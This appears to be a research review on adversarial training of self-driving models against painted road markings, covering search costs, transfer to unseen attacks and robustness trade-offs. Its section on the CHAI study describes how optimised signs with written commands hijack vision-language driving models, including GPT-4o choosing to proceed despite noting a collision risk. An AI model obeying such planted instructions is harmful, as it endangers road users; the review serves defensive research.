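Assume that the developer trains on 100 stretches of road for 10 rounds. Both numbers are guesses, since nobody has established how many a model would need. The total is then

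$$100 \times 10 \times 8.3\ \text{hours} \approx 8{,}300\ \text{hours}$$

Boloor and colleagues ran up to 16 copies of CARLA at once on eight graphics processors. With the same equipment, the searches would take about 22 days, not counting model training.

This estimate may be low. Yang and colleagues report 7 to 25 hours for a Bayesian search of 1,000 drives, which would put the total at 18 to 65 days on 16 simulators. Searching for more complicated patterns would also take more drives.

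A car manufacturer could do all of this, but it makes experiments slow. Comparing five versions of the threat set would take about four months of simulator time. Shorter searches would save money but might miss the worst patterns, and the model would then train on weaker attacks.

### Gradients through composited frames

Differentiable image compositing avoids most of these drives by inserting the pattern into recorded frames, using the same formula that can produce images for data augmentation. Every step from the pattern's colour to the model's steering output is then differentiable, so the program can calculate how to change the pattern to make the steering worse.

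Let $J$ be the score that the attacker wants to raise. The usual gradient calculation gives $\partial J/\partial I'(n)$, the effect on $J$ of a small change to pixel $n$ in the composited frame. For a single figure with paint colour $c$, the program adds up these effects over all the pixels that show paint:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial c} = C^{\top} \sum_n V(G(n))\, \frac{\partial J}{\partial I'(n)}$$

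As before, $G$ maps a pixel to the road surface, $V$ is 1 inside the figure and 0 outside, and $C$ converts paint colour into camera colour. The program then sums the result over all frames.

Shape is harder, because a pixel switches almost abruptly from asphalt to paint as an edge moves across it. Yang and colleagues therefore approximate the gradient from two extra images. If the width $w$ is currently 20.4, the program might draw the figure with widths of 20 and 21, written $w^-$ and $w^+$, and compare them:

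$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w} \approx \frac{1}{w^+ - w^-} \sum_n \frac{\partial J}{\partial I'(n)} \cdot \big(I'_{w^+}(n) - I'_{w^-}(n)\big)$$

The same method works for length, angle and sideways offset. The search takes 250 steps from each of four random starting patterns, and none of these 1,000 steps needs a simulated drive. Including the 61 calibration drives, each search took at most 2.5 hours per stretch of road. The 1,000 searches in the computing-time estimate would then take no more than 2,500 hours, or six and a half days on 16 machines. Reusing the calibration from one round to the next would save more time, provided the retrained model still follows nearly the same path on unmarked roads.

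The table compares the resulting attacks with Bayesian search. Deviation measures how far the car strayed from its normal path, averaged over all 40 stretches of road. The other columns give the average penalty points on bends.

| Rectangles | Deviation, Bayesian | Deviation, gradient | Left bends, Bayesian | Left bends, gradient | Right bends, Bayesian | Right bends, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
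| 1 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 5.53 | 4.79 | 6.11 | 8.78 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 5.28 | 5.28 | 7.33 | 8.28 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 5.47 | 5.45 | 5.98 | 8.94 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 5.00 | 4.55 | 6.33 | 9.73 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 5.60 | 6.65 | 7.92 | 9.04 |

The gradient search caused larger deviations than Bayesian search with every number of rectangles, and its lead grew as the patterns became more complicated. But on left bends, Bayesian search did as well or better when the patterns had fewer than five rectangles. A defender who relied only on gradients could miss some of the worst patterns on those bends.

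The comparison may also understate what Bayesian search can do on straight roads, where the gap in penalty points was widest. Both methods used an objective based on the summed difference in steering from a normal drive, which has the same weakness as the steering sum. Bayesian search calculates this objective from simulated drives, in which the car's corrections can hide its swerves. The objective suits the gradient search better because that method uses recorded frames, in which the car never has to correct a swerve caused by the paint.

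Gradients would also allow adversarial training with less computation. PBCAT calculates the gradients for the patch and for the detector's parameters in a single backward pass, so training takes about as much computation as usual. A driving model could train in the same way, with one pattern for each stretch of road that is updated throughout training. However, the patterns might then adapt more slowly than the model and never become very damaging.

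### Errors that a trained model could exploit

Patterns that Yang and colleagues designed on composited frames also caused infractions when CARLA rendered the paint itself. The composites were therefore realistic enough to fool a model that had never trained on them. Adversarial training, however, could teach a model to tell composited paint from rendered paint, because every composited line in the training data is one it should ignore. If the model learned to recognise the compositing, its training loss would fall and the search would find few damaging patterns, but real paint could still mislead it.

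A network could use colour to distinguish composited lines from real ones. Yang and colleagues fitted one colour conversion for all frames on a stretch of road, so a composited line keeps the same brightness where it passes through a shadow. It also hides the texture of the asphalt completely, while worn paint lets some of it show through. People might not notice these differences. Cheng and colleagues had 100 people rate the realism of composited scenes from their own study, and the average was 7.7 out of 10, but a network can pick up regularities that people overlook.

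Small errors in the projection are another clue. The program uses 60 calibration points to estimate the mapping $G$ separately for each frame, so a line may shift slightly against the asphalt between frames. A planner that combines several frames could detect this movement.

One remedy is to use the same program to composite markings that the model must obey, such as real lane lines, so that traces of compositing no longer indicate that a line is harmless. The developer could also use CARLA to render the worst patterns in every round. At one drive per search, this would add only 1,000 drives to the whole training, or a little over eight hours on a single simulator.

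Yang and colleagues recorded three paths for each stretch of road. A retrained model might brake hard at the paint or swerve beyond those paths, and the composited frames would not show what happens next. Using five or seven paths did not consistently increase penalties against the original model, but it might be necessary against a model that has learned to handle the first three.

If the retrained model's gradients are misleading, the gradient search could also stall at harmless patterns. Bayesian search doesn't use gradients, so a developer could run it on a few stretches of road after each round. The next round of training could then include any patterns it found that the gradient search had missed.

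## Whether protection extends to attacks not seen in training

A developer who trains a driving model on adversarial markings has to choose the markings in advance, but an attacker can use others. Suppose that the training used straight black lines on a set of simulated roads in clear weather. An attack could then be new in five ways, listed roughly from the most familiar to the least:

1. The position or angle is new. A black line lies where no training line lay.
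2. The pattern is new, for example a zigzag or a group of coloured rectangles.
3. The road or the weather is new.
4. The physical medium is new. The attacker uses a patch, a shadow or projected light instead of paint.
5. The route into the model is new. The attacker writes words that a vision-language driving model reads as an instruction.

Nobody seems to have tested an end-to-end driving model trained on adversarial markings against attacks not seen in training. The evidence comes mainly from work on image classifiers, depth estimation and attacks on undefended models, and from two related studies of attacks on steering commands.

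### New positions and patterns

A defence can fail when an attack changes only its position. Rao and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier on patches in one fixed place. When the attacker could move the patch, the classifier failed almost as often as one trained without patches. As a car approaches a painted line, the line appears at many heights in the image, so driving footage already includes some variation in position. The line's angle to the lane and its distance from the kerb stay the same during the drive, so the developer has to vary those.

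Protection can also extend to new patterns if they resemble the training patterns closely enough. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik trained classifiers on adversarial rectangles, and these classifiers resisted stickers of other shapes. Cheng and colleagues trained a depth network on strong local changes, and it resisted a separate patch attack.

In both cases, the training examples and the attacks strongly changed a limited part of the image. Stop-sign classifiers trained on faint changes to every pixel did much worse against stickers. This makes it plausible that training a driving model on black lines would help against black zigzags, but less plausible that it would help against faint noise.

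### Training on several kinds of change at once

A developer could try to cover more attacks by training on more kinds of perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared two ways of doing this. Both search for a separate adversarial version of each training image for every kind of perturbation. One then trains on all the resulting images, and the other trains only on the image with the highest loss.

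They tested the methods on CIFAR10, the set of small photographs Rao and colleagues also used. One attack could change every pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255. Another had a limit on the sum of all changes (an ℓ1 budget), which allowed it to switch about eight colour values from black to white. A third could rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly when the attacker could choose the more damaging of two attacks for each image.

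| Training | Faint noise or ℓ1 changes | Faint noise or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Faint noise only | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| The other attack only | 53.1 | 0.0 |
| Both, all altered images | 59.4 | 65.2 |
| Both, only the worst image | 61.1 | 65.7 |

Training on both attacks worked far better than training on faint noise alone. For faint noise and ℓ1 changes, the best result was still 5.1 percentage points below the 66.2% possible if protecting against one attack did not weaken protection against the other.

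Tramèr and Boneh explain the conflict with a simple artificial task. A classifier has to work out a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, from the numbers $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_d$. The first number equals $y$ with probability $p_0$. Each of the others carries only a weak hint:

$$x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Take $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 2$, so that $\eta = 0.02$. A classifier that adds up the weak hints is right about 98% of the time, because their sum averages 200 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 100. Someone who can change only a few numbers slightly can hardly affect that sum, but shifting every number by 0.04 reverses it. A classifier that relies on $x_0$ has the opposite weakness. It ignores a shift of 0.04, but an attacker with a total budget of 2 can spend it all on $x_0$ and reverse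 the answer.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this task can do better than chance when its accuracy is averaged over the two attacks. Driving is loosely similar. A painter can imitate a lane line, which is a strong local cue that faint noise cannot easily erase. Noise can instead disrupt the thousands of faint cues across the rest of the image, which the painter cannot alter. However, the artificial task is much simpler than classifying real images, and the measured loss on photographs was a few percentage points, so the conflict may not be severe.

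An attacker can also combine changes. When Tramèr and Boneh mixed weaker versions of the noise and the rotation, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on photographs and from 83.8% to 62.6% on handwritten digits. A driving model trained separately on painted lines and on patches could fail when a short line and a small patch appear together.

Training on several attacks can also make a model look more robust than it is. On handwritten digits, training against three kinds of pixel change produced a network that ignored pixel values below a threshold. Its loss stayed flat and then jumped, so gradient attacks had no slope to follow. Attacks that do not use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. A driving model could learn a similar threshold for the darkness of a line, and a gradient search might then miss lines just beyond it.

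*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which presents a rival method, suggests that repeated attacks from random starting points might lower the accuracies reported by Tramèr and Boneh. But Tramèr and Boneh's paper describes 20 such restarts for the gradient attacks on photographs, so the criticism may apply to an earlier version.

The computing time for the inner search grows in proportion to the number of attack types. The search for road markings already takes weeks of simulator time, and adding patches, shadows and projected light could quadruple that time. The developer would still have to anticipate each type.

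### Attacks kept out of training

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) measures protection against attacks that the developer did not anticipate. The researchers trained 48 models, each against one attack, and tested them against eight, using 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their main score averages over six attacks that the tested models had not trained on. One changes pixels under an ℓ1 budget, one warps the image, one alters it in the compressed form used by JPEG files, and three add fog, snow or a striped texture. The attacker optimises each effect against the model.

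Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues compare each model with models trained for the attack in question. For attack $A$ at six strengths $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_6$, the score is

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

Here Acc is the tested model's accuracy under the attack, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against the same attack achieved. A score of 50 means the tested model was half as accurate as the models trained specifically against each attack.

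| Training | Score against ℓ∞ noise | Average score against the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ noise, budget 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞ noise, budget 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ noise, budget 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞ noise, budget 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2 noise, budget 2,400 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training on ℓ∞ noise gave some protection against unseen attacks, raising the score from 14.0 to 42.3, but this was still less than half of what specialised training achieved. Raising the budget from 4 to 16 improved protection against the training attack but reduced it against the others, which suggests that the models were specialising. Kang and colleagues also report that training on more attacks did not easily improve the result.

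One model trained on ℓ2 noise seemed to resist slight image warping but failed when the warping was stronger. A developer who tested a driving model only with short, faint markings unlike those in its training could likewise overestimate its protection.

Another approach defines the threat set by what people would notice. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2020) proposed this as a defence against unseen attacks. A neural network $\phi$ converts images into lists of learned features, and the set contains every image whose features stay close to those of the original:

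$$S(x) = \{\,x' : \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

This set can include both a small warp and a slight change of colour, although they change the pixels in very different ways. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience against adversarial examples, describes work that combined this kind of training with an extra penalty in the loss. This gave the best protection then known against imperceptible attacks that were not used in training.

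Painted lines are easy to see, so a perceptual set with a small budget would exclude them. A budget large enough to include them would probably also allow an attacker to erase real lane lines, as a large pixel budget does. According to *Position*, most research on attacks not seen in training covers changes people can't see, and researchers understand little about which other attacks a defence will cover.

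### New roads and new weather

Most of the driving evidence on new roads or new weather is about attacks rather than defences. The patterns that Yang and colleagues designed for a clear noon still worked in rain, but we can't tell from this whether a defence would. The closest result for a defended planner is that MA²T slightly reduced the average planning error on images with snow, frost or low contrast, but those images contained no adversarial markings.

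Randomly chosen weather is also a weak test. Kang and colleagues found that random fog and snow barely affected their classifiers, whereas optimised versions caused confident errors, even though the optimised snowflakes were often fainter than the random ones. An attacker cannot control individual snowflakes but can wait for wet asphalt or a low sun before putting down a patch. A defence therefore needs to work in the least favourable weather that occurs on that road, and an average over random weather could hide a failure in those conditions.

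### Patches, shadows and projected light

The best-tested change of medium is from a digital image to a printed patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that most defences that worked on digital patches also worked on printed ones. Shadows and projected light differ more from paint, because they change the lighting without covering the road surface.

Let $I$ be the recorded brightness of a point on the road. Opaque paint replaces $I$ with the brightness of the paint. A shadow or a projector multiplies it instead:

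$$I' = kI$$

with $k < 1$ in a shadow and $k > 1$ under projected light, as long as the camera responds in proportion to the light. Suppose that the asphalt has a brightness of 0.40 and a white lane line 0.80. Black paint brings both to 0.05 and hides the lane line. A shadow with $k = 0.5$ gives 0.20 and 0.40, and projected light with $k = 1.2$ gives 0.48 and 0.96. In both cases the lane line is still twice as bright as the asphalt.

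A model that learned to ignore evenly black strips might not treat a shadow the same way. But ordinary driving data contains many shadows of trees and lamp posts, so a model may already have learned to ignore them. An optimised shadow could still fall at an angle that is rare in the data. Projected light is less like anything that occurs naturally, and a projector can switch on just before the car arrives or change its pattern from frame to frame. Training with one fixed pattern for each drive would not cover such changes.

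It is unclear whether anyone has tested models trained on painted attacks against shadows or projections. Recent work on depth estimation shows that one weakness can affect very different systems. The University of Florida press release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes attacks on stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two views of the same scene. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of it then seemed close enough to trigger automatic braking.

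Repeated patterns misled every type of sensor, algorithm and AI model that the team tested. Regular objects such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker. The researchers changed how the systems handle repetition instead of just training them on more patterns. The press release gives no error rates, and a driving model with a single forward camera does not match two views as these systems do. The result supports looking for the cause of a failure, but it doesn't show that failures on road markings have a similarly simple cause.

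### Words that a model reads as instructions

Written instructions can mislead a driving model without looking like a kerb or a lane line. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs with short commands to mislead models that process images and text together. One target was DriveLM, a driving system that asks such a model a series of questions about six camera images to obtain an action, such as braking or turning left.

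The attacker can query the model but cannot see its parameters. The search looks for one sign $\pi$, consisting of words and colours, that works on as many images as possible:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\, g(I_i, \pi)) = y_i^{t}\big]$$

Here $g$ inserts the sign into image $I_i$, $p$ is the system's text prompt, and $y_i^{t}$ is the action the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the model $f$ chooses that action and 0 otherwise.

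A second language model first suggests short commands. The program puts each one into the images in high-contrast colours, records the target model's response, and returns the result to the language model so that it can suggest better ones. This produces a list of up to ten commands. The program then samples combinations of command, letter colour and background colour, keeps the most successful, and samples more often from combinations similar to them.

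The researchers used two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5, without further training for driving. With GPT-4o, the attack on DriveLM succeeded in 81.78% of tests on the images used to design the signs and in 81.92% of tests on new images. The program inserted these signs digitally. In a separate experiment, the researchers put printed signs on or beside a robot that blocked the path of a small robot car. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model chose the attacker's action.

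| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | 2.08 | 81.92 | 33.08 | 51.25 |
| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead | 4.28 | 87.76 | 17.40 | 54.29 |
| Robot car, sign beside it | 4.28 | 92.50 | 17.40 | 42.14 |

The attack's effect on InternVL2.5 is smaller than it looks, because the model chose the attacker's action on a third of the new DriveLM images even without a sign. The DriveLM tests used still images from nuScenes, so a wrong command did not move a car. The robot percentages also appear to count the model's decisions on photographs, not completed collisions. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may react differently.

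In one robot test, GPT-4o generated a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then recommended moving forward because the sign read "PROCEED ONWARD". In another test, a sign made the model turn left although a real stop sign was in view. The attack also worked in Chinese and Spanish, and with the mixed phrase "Turn izquierda".

The wording mattered more than the colours. When the target action was to proceed, the full attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 84.23% of cases, compared with 66.15% for good wording in plain colours and 58.33% for optimised colours with a phrase chosen at random from the list. In another of the study's tasks, choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing, a conventional adversarial patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded in only 10% of cases, though against a different model.

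Training on meaningless black lines would not have prepared a model for signs with written commands. Such training teaches the model to ignore certain shapes when steering, whereas a written command works because the model interprets its meaning. Signs also make the training labels harder to choose. The car should brake for people crossing regardless of any sign, but at an empty junction, a "turn left" sign might come from an attacker or a road worker. Burbano and colleagues therefore reject simply removing text from the images. They argue that the system has to judge whether an instruction suits the situation, and they leave adversarial training to future work.

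CHAI put its words on signs. The same words painted on asphalt would be an adversarial marking, but CHAI's success rates may not apply to them because the camera would see the letters at a shallow angle. Real roads already carry words such as "SLOW", so a model can't safely ignore all painted text.

### Adversarial training against learned steering attacks

*Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of how far adversarial training in driving depends on knowing the attack, though it does not involve road markings. The attacker altered the steering command after the driving system had computed it. The experiments used the CARLA simulator and a motorway on which the car had to overtake six slower vehicles.

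The study compared three driving systems. The modular system plans a path and uses a feedback controller to follow it. The end-to-end system uses a learned model to turn images, in which colours mark each object's type, directly into driving commands. The feature-fused system also uses a learned model, but its model receives eight numbers, such as the car's speed and its angle to the planned path, instead of images.

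The attacker is itself a model trained by reinforcement learning. It watches through a camera or a motion sensor and intervenes when the car is beside another vehicle. If $\Delta a_t$ is the steering adjustment chosen by the driving system and $\delta_t$ is the attacker's addition, the new steering command is

$$a'_t = 0.1\,(\Delta a_t + \delta_t) + 0.9\,a_{t-1}, \qquad |\delta_t| \le \varepsilon$$

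With $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker can shift the command by at most 0.1 per step of a tenth of a second. If the driving system did not respond, a constant push would bring the steering to 65% of its limit within one second. At this strength, the camera-based attack reduced the end-to-end model's driving reward by 84%.

The modular system performed well under weak attacks but was highly vulnerable to strong ones. The end-to-end model steered less precisely to begin with but withstood strong attacks better. The feature-fused system remained stable up to a certain attack strength, then deteriorated sharply.

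*Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, an earlier study by the same group (Wu, Zhou and colleagues), examined adversarial training. The researchers trained the end-to-end model further under the camera attack, setting the attack's strength at random for each drive. The model then drove better under attack but worse without one, which they attribute to overfitting to the attacked drives. A second version kept the original network for normal driving and added another for attacks. It avoided this problem and performed better under attack, but the developer still needed to know the attacker's strategy beforehand.

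Wu, Lou and colleagues conclude that adversarial training overfits and relies on known attack patterns. Their alternative adds a learned correction to the modular system's feedback controller and activates the correction only when a detector detects abnormal movement. The method reduced deviations from the planned path by up to 78% under attack.

These attacks changed one number per time step, and varying their strength during training did not remove the dependence on a known strategy. This is discouraging because painted patterns can vary in many more ways. But the comparison has limits, because the driving model had no advance sign of the attack. A painted line is visible in the camera image before the car reaches it, so a model has a chance to learn what to ignore. The proposed detector would probably not help against paint, because a misled driving model issues the wrong command itself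 and the car then moves exactly as commanded.

### Shared causes and memorised patterns

Protection could extend to new markings that mislead the model for the same reason as those seen in training. Boloor and colleagues suspected that the network mistook black lines for a kerb. If they were right, a model that learned to tell a flat strip from a raised edge should also handle a zigzag, a strip of tar or the edge of a shadow. The transfer from rectangles to stickers fits this idea, although it doesn't show what the classifiers had learned.

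However, the model can do well in training without learning the difference between flat and raised. If every false line in the training data is black and evenly coloured, the model can reach a low loss by ignoring evenly black strips. A grey patch or a shadow with the same outline could then still look like a kerb. Tramèr and Boneh's results suggest that memorisation is a danger. Their classifiers trained on two kinds of attack reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but only 59 to 66% on new images under the worse attack.

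To distinguish the two explanations, a developer could train one copy of a driving model on black lines and leave another untrained on markings. Both would drive over grey strips, tar seams and shadows whose edges lie at the angles that made the original model swerve. If the trained copy failed less often than the other on all of them, it probably learned something about flat edges in general. If it improved only on black lines, it more likely learned what those lines look like.

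The choice of training patterns can make memorisation less likely. Varying colour, texture and outline while keeping the misleading edge would make appearance a less useful shortcut. The inner search could also optimise patterns to work on several roads. In the drone-landing test of Burbano and colleagues, signs optimised for single images succeeded 84.35% of the time on those images but 48.44% on new ones. Signs optimised for several images succeeded 72.75% of the time on those images and 71.38% on new ones. Such markings would be less likely to exploit a peculiarity of one road, so training on them might teach the model more about roads it has not seen.

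## What the defence costs in ordinary driving

A driving model that has learned to ignore false markings may also ignore real ones. Ordinary tests detect some of the decline in performance. For example, MA²T raised UniAD's planning error on clean images from 1.08 to 1.28 metres. But roadworks and badly worn lines are rare in such tests, so a model could stop responding to them with little effect on its score.

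### One dark line, two correct actions

Suppose a dark diagonal line on a straight concrete road drifts 3 metres left over 60 metres. In one scene the line is a skid mark, and the car should drive straight. In the other, a road crew has shifted the lane left around roadworks, and the line is the lane's new right-hand edge. White lines on pale concrete sometimes have black borders for contrast. Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues (2024) included such lines in their Texas road tests for *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*. In the roadworks scene, traffic has worn away most of the white, so the camera records mainly the black.

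Mistaking either scene for the other is dangerous. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. The diagonal shifts 5 centimetres sideways per metre of road, so a car that makes the wrong choice starts to leave its lane after 17 metres, or 1.1 seconds at 54 km/h.

Several cues separate the scenes, but all of them can fail:

| Cue | Skid mark | Lane shift | How it can fail |
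|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Black throughout | Traces of white or orange | Wear and darkness hide colour, and an attacker can buy paint |
| Continuity | Starts and stops within the lane | Joins a lane line at each end | The far end may be out of view |
| Cones | None | Stand along the line | An attacker can put out cones |
| Other traffic | Drives across it | Follows it | The road may be empty |
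| Map | Shows the lane going straight | May still show the old lane | Roadworks can make the map wrong |

Orange paint could strengthen the colour cue, and the trade association ATSSA (2023) suggests it might help machine vision recognise a lane shift. Cones matter most where the old lines are still visible. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of driving situations in different countries, includes such a case, where the expected action is to prioritise the temporary markings.

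Now suppose that a developer labels both lines as meaningless in the augmented data. Training then penalises the model for steering along the diagonal whether or not cones stand beside it, so the cones are no longer a useful cue. A developer could do this by accident. In a simulator, a convenient source of labels is an automated driver that follows the map, and it would drive straight through the lane shift unless someone had updated the map.

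Correct labels don't solve the problem if the cues are too small or too far away for the model to detect. With a squared-error loss, the best output for images that look the same is the average of their labels. If 19 out of 20 such images need no steering and one needs 0.10 to the left, the average is 0.005, and the car continues almost straight ahead, into the roadworks. Adding more harmless lines to the training data lowers the average further.

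### The trade-off between robustness and accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that a model sometimes has to give up clean accuracy to become robust. Their artificial task is much like the one that Tramèr and Boneh used to show a conflict between two attacks. The strong cue is right with probability $p$, the many weak cues together are right more than 99% of the time, and a small shift of every cue reverses only the weak ones. For any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, the theorem states that

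$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

If $p = 0.95$, the strong cue is wrong on 5% of clean inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of these inputs wrong, so it must usually follow the weak cues when they conflict with the strong one. The attack creates the same conflict on the other 95% of inputs, but there the weak cues are wrong. The classifier still usually follows them, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong cue scores 95% with or without the attack. In this task, giving up about four percentage points of clean accuracy therefore raises robust accuracy from at most 19% to 95%.

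The result holds only if the strong cue is sometimes wrong, the last few points of accuracy depend on the weak cues, and the attacker can reverse those cues. Even unlimited data cannot then remove the trade-off. In experiments on real images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few training examples, especially for handwritten digits, but reduced it with all the data.

Similarly, a model that learns to rely less on dark edges, because paint can imitate them, may drive worse where a kerb is the only visible boundary.

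The theorem does not apply to every task. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if inputs with different labels always lie at least $2r$ apart, some classifier labels every input correctly, even after any change smaller than $r$. This classifier gives each altered input the label of the nearest class. The task of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet this condition because its two classes overlap.

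An attacker can exactly reproduce any real lane shift that is marked with paint alone, and no model that relies only on the camera could obey the real shift and ignore the copy. If real shifts always come with cones, however, someone who has only paint cannot copy them completely, so a model could in principle follow the real shifts and ignore the imitations.

Even when a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple method learns to classify clean inputs perfectly. Yet every learning method averages below 51% robust accuracy across the family, about the same as guessing. Human drivers' robustness therefore doesn't prove that a model can learn to be equally robust from examples, though the theorem doesn't show that driving belongs to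 such a family.

### When ignoring changes becomes a weakness

Adversarial training can also do harm that a clean test does not detect. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied what they call excessive invariance, where a change to the input alters the correct answer but the model's answer stays the same. For example, changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an overly robust classifier still outputs 3.

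The defence can worsen ordinary driving when its threat set, the changes the model is trained to ignore, includes some that alter the correct action, such as a convincing temporary lane line. Training keeps the original label for all of them. Tramèr and colleagues prove that defining a distance measure that always separates harmless changes from meaningful ones is as hard as solving the classification task itself. For roads, this suggests that a simple rule about the colour or length of markings won't produce a perfect threat set.

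In one experiment, a digit classifier was mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate when pixels changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee assumed that the original labels stayed correct. When people relabelled 100 images that a program had altered within that limit, the classifier's labels matched theirs on 63%. On 50 images altered by hand, the labels matched on 12%.

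An undefended network agreed with people on 80% of images in which a few changed pixels had altered the digit people saw, while five robust models agreed on 27% to 58%. All six models classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference. Adding rotated and shifted digits to adversarial training helped, but models trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended network.

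The researchers ran these small tests on digits because no other image data set had models with strong robustness. But *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) found that altering only 100 training images could also make a photograph classifier excessively invariant around those images. A small batch of wrongly labelled lane shifts might therefore harm a driving model even when its training set is large.

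Training on both pixel noise and changes to the object itself can recover part of the loss. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained a digit classifier on both. The program that changed the digits gave some of them the label of the starting image, and ten people chose the labels for others. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

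| Training | Unaltered digits | Pixel noise | Changed digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Pixel noise only | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Noise, then changed digits with program labels | 92.0 | 17.4 | 28.0 |
| Noise, then changed digits with human labels | 99.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| Both together, with human labels | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

The program's labels did the most harm. They resemble those in a driving data set that keeps the original steering for every painted line, even lines that should change it. Training on both kinds of image together gave the best balance, but each attack test used only 100 images, so the last two figures for changed digits differ by about four images. The equivalent for driving would be to mix false markings and genuine lane shifts in every round of training and have people check the labels.

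### More data and larger models

Training at larger scale has made image classifiers more robust, but slowly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier trained on 300 million synthetic images that reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR10 under AutoAttack, three points above the previous best. Ordinary classifiers score close to 100% on clean CIFAR10 images. The researchers predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors.

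In their small study, human viewers also gave answers that didn't match the original labels for about 10% of the attacked images, because the changes had made those labels unsuitable. This explains part of the remaining gap, which more data cannot close because the test marks correct answers as wrong. A road-marking defence would have the same problem if it counted every response to a new line as a failure.

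Ordinary scaling gives smaller gains. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models and found that ten times more data reduced attack success by 3.2% on average, while making the model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. The attacks included random changes and masks and did not use the models' gradients, so these figures are weak evidence about the worst case. Some models trained on carefully selected data did better than models trained on much larger collections.

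*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that models should rely on features that cause the correct answer, because other correlations can fail when conditions change. In driving, the correct path depends on where the highway authority has put the lane. A camera cannot see who painted a line, so a causal model would still need other evidence, such as cones or an up-to-date roadworks notice, to tell whether the authority put it there.

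### Worn and temporary markings on real roads

Production cars already have trouble with some genuine markings. The evidence comes mainly from lane keeping assist, which helps a supervising driver stay in lane. None of the studies below tested a model trained to ignore false markings.

*Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that faded lines, low contrast between line and road, and sharp curves were the most common factors in failures in recordings of real driving. On a pale road with white lines, one car drifted 0.4 metres right and then 0.8 metres left as a truck passed on that side. Where the right-hand line changed at a merge, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 moved 0.4 metres left and its lane keeping later switched off. A Ford Mach-E stayed centred where two roads diverged, and the researchers suspect that it did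 so by following the unchanged left-hand line.

A car may also fail to detect a line without warning the driver. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed 39,800 seconds of difficult driving in 13 car models from three manufacturers. They compared each car's lane display with the confidence of OpenPilot's vision model on the same road. That confidence was low in 8% of seconds on clear markings, 13% on faded ones and 24% where the lines were covered. The differences were not statistically significant after adjustment for speed, curves and other conditions.

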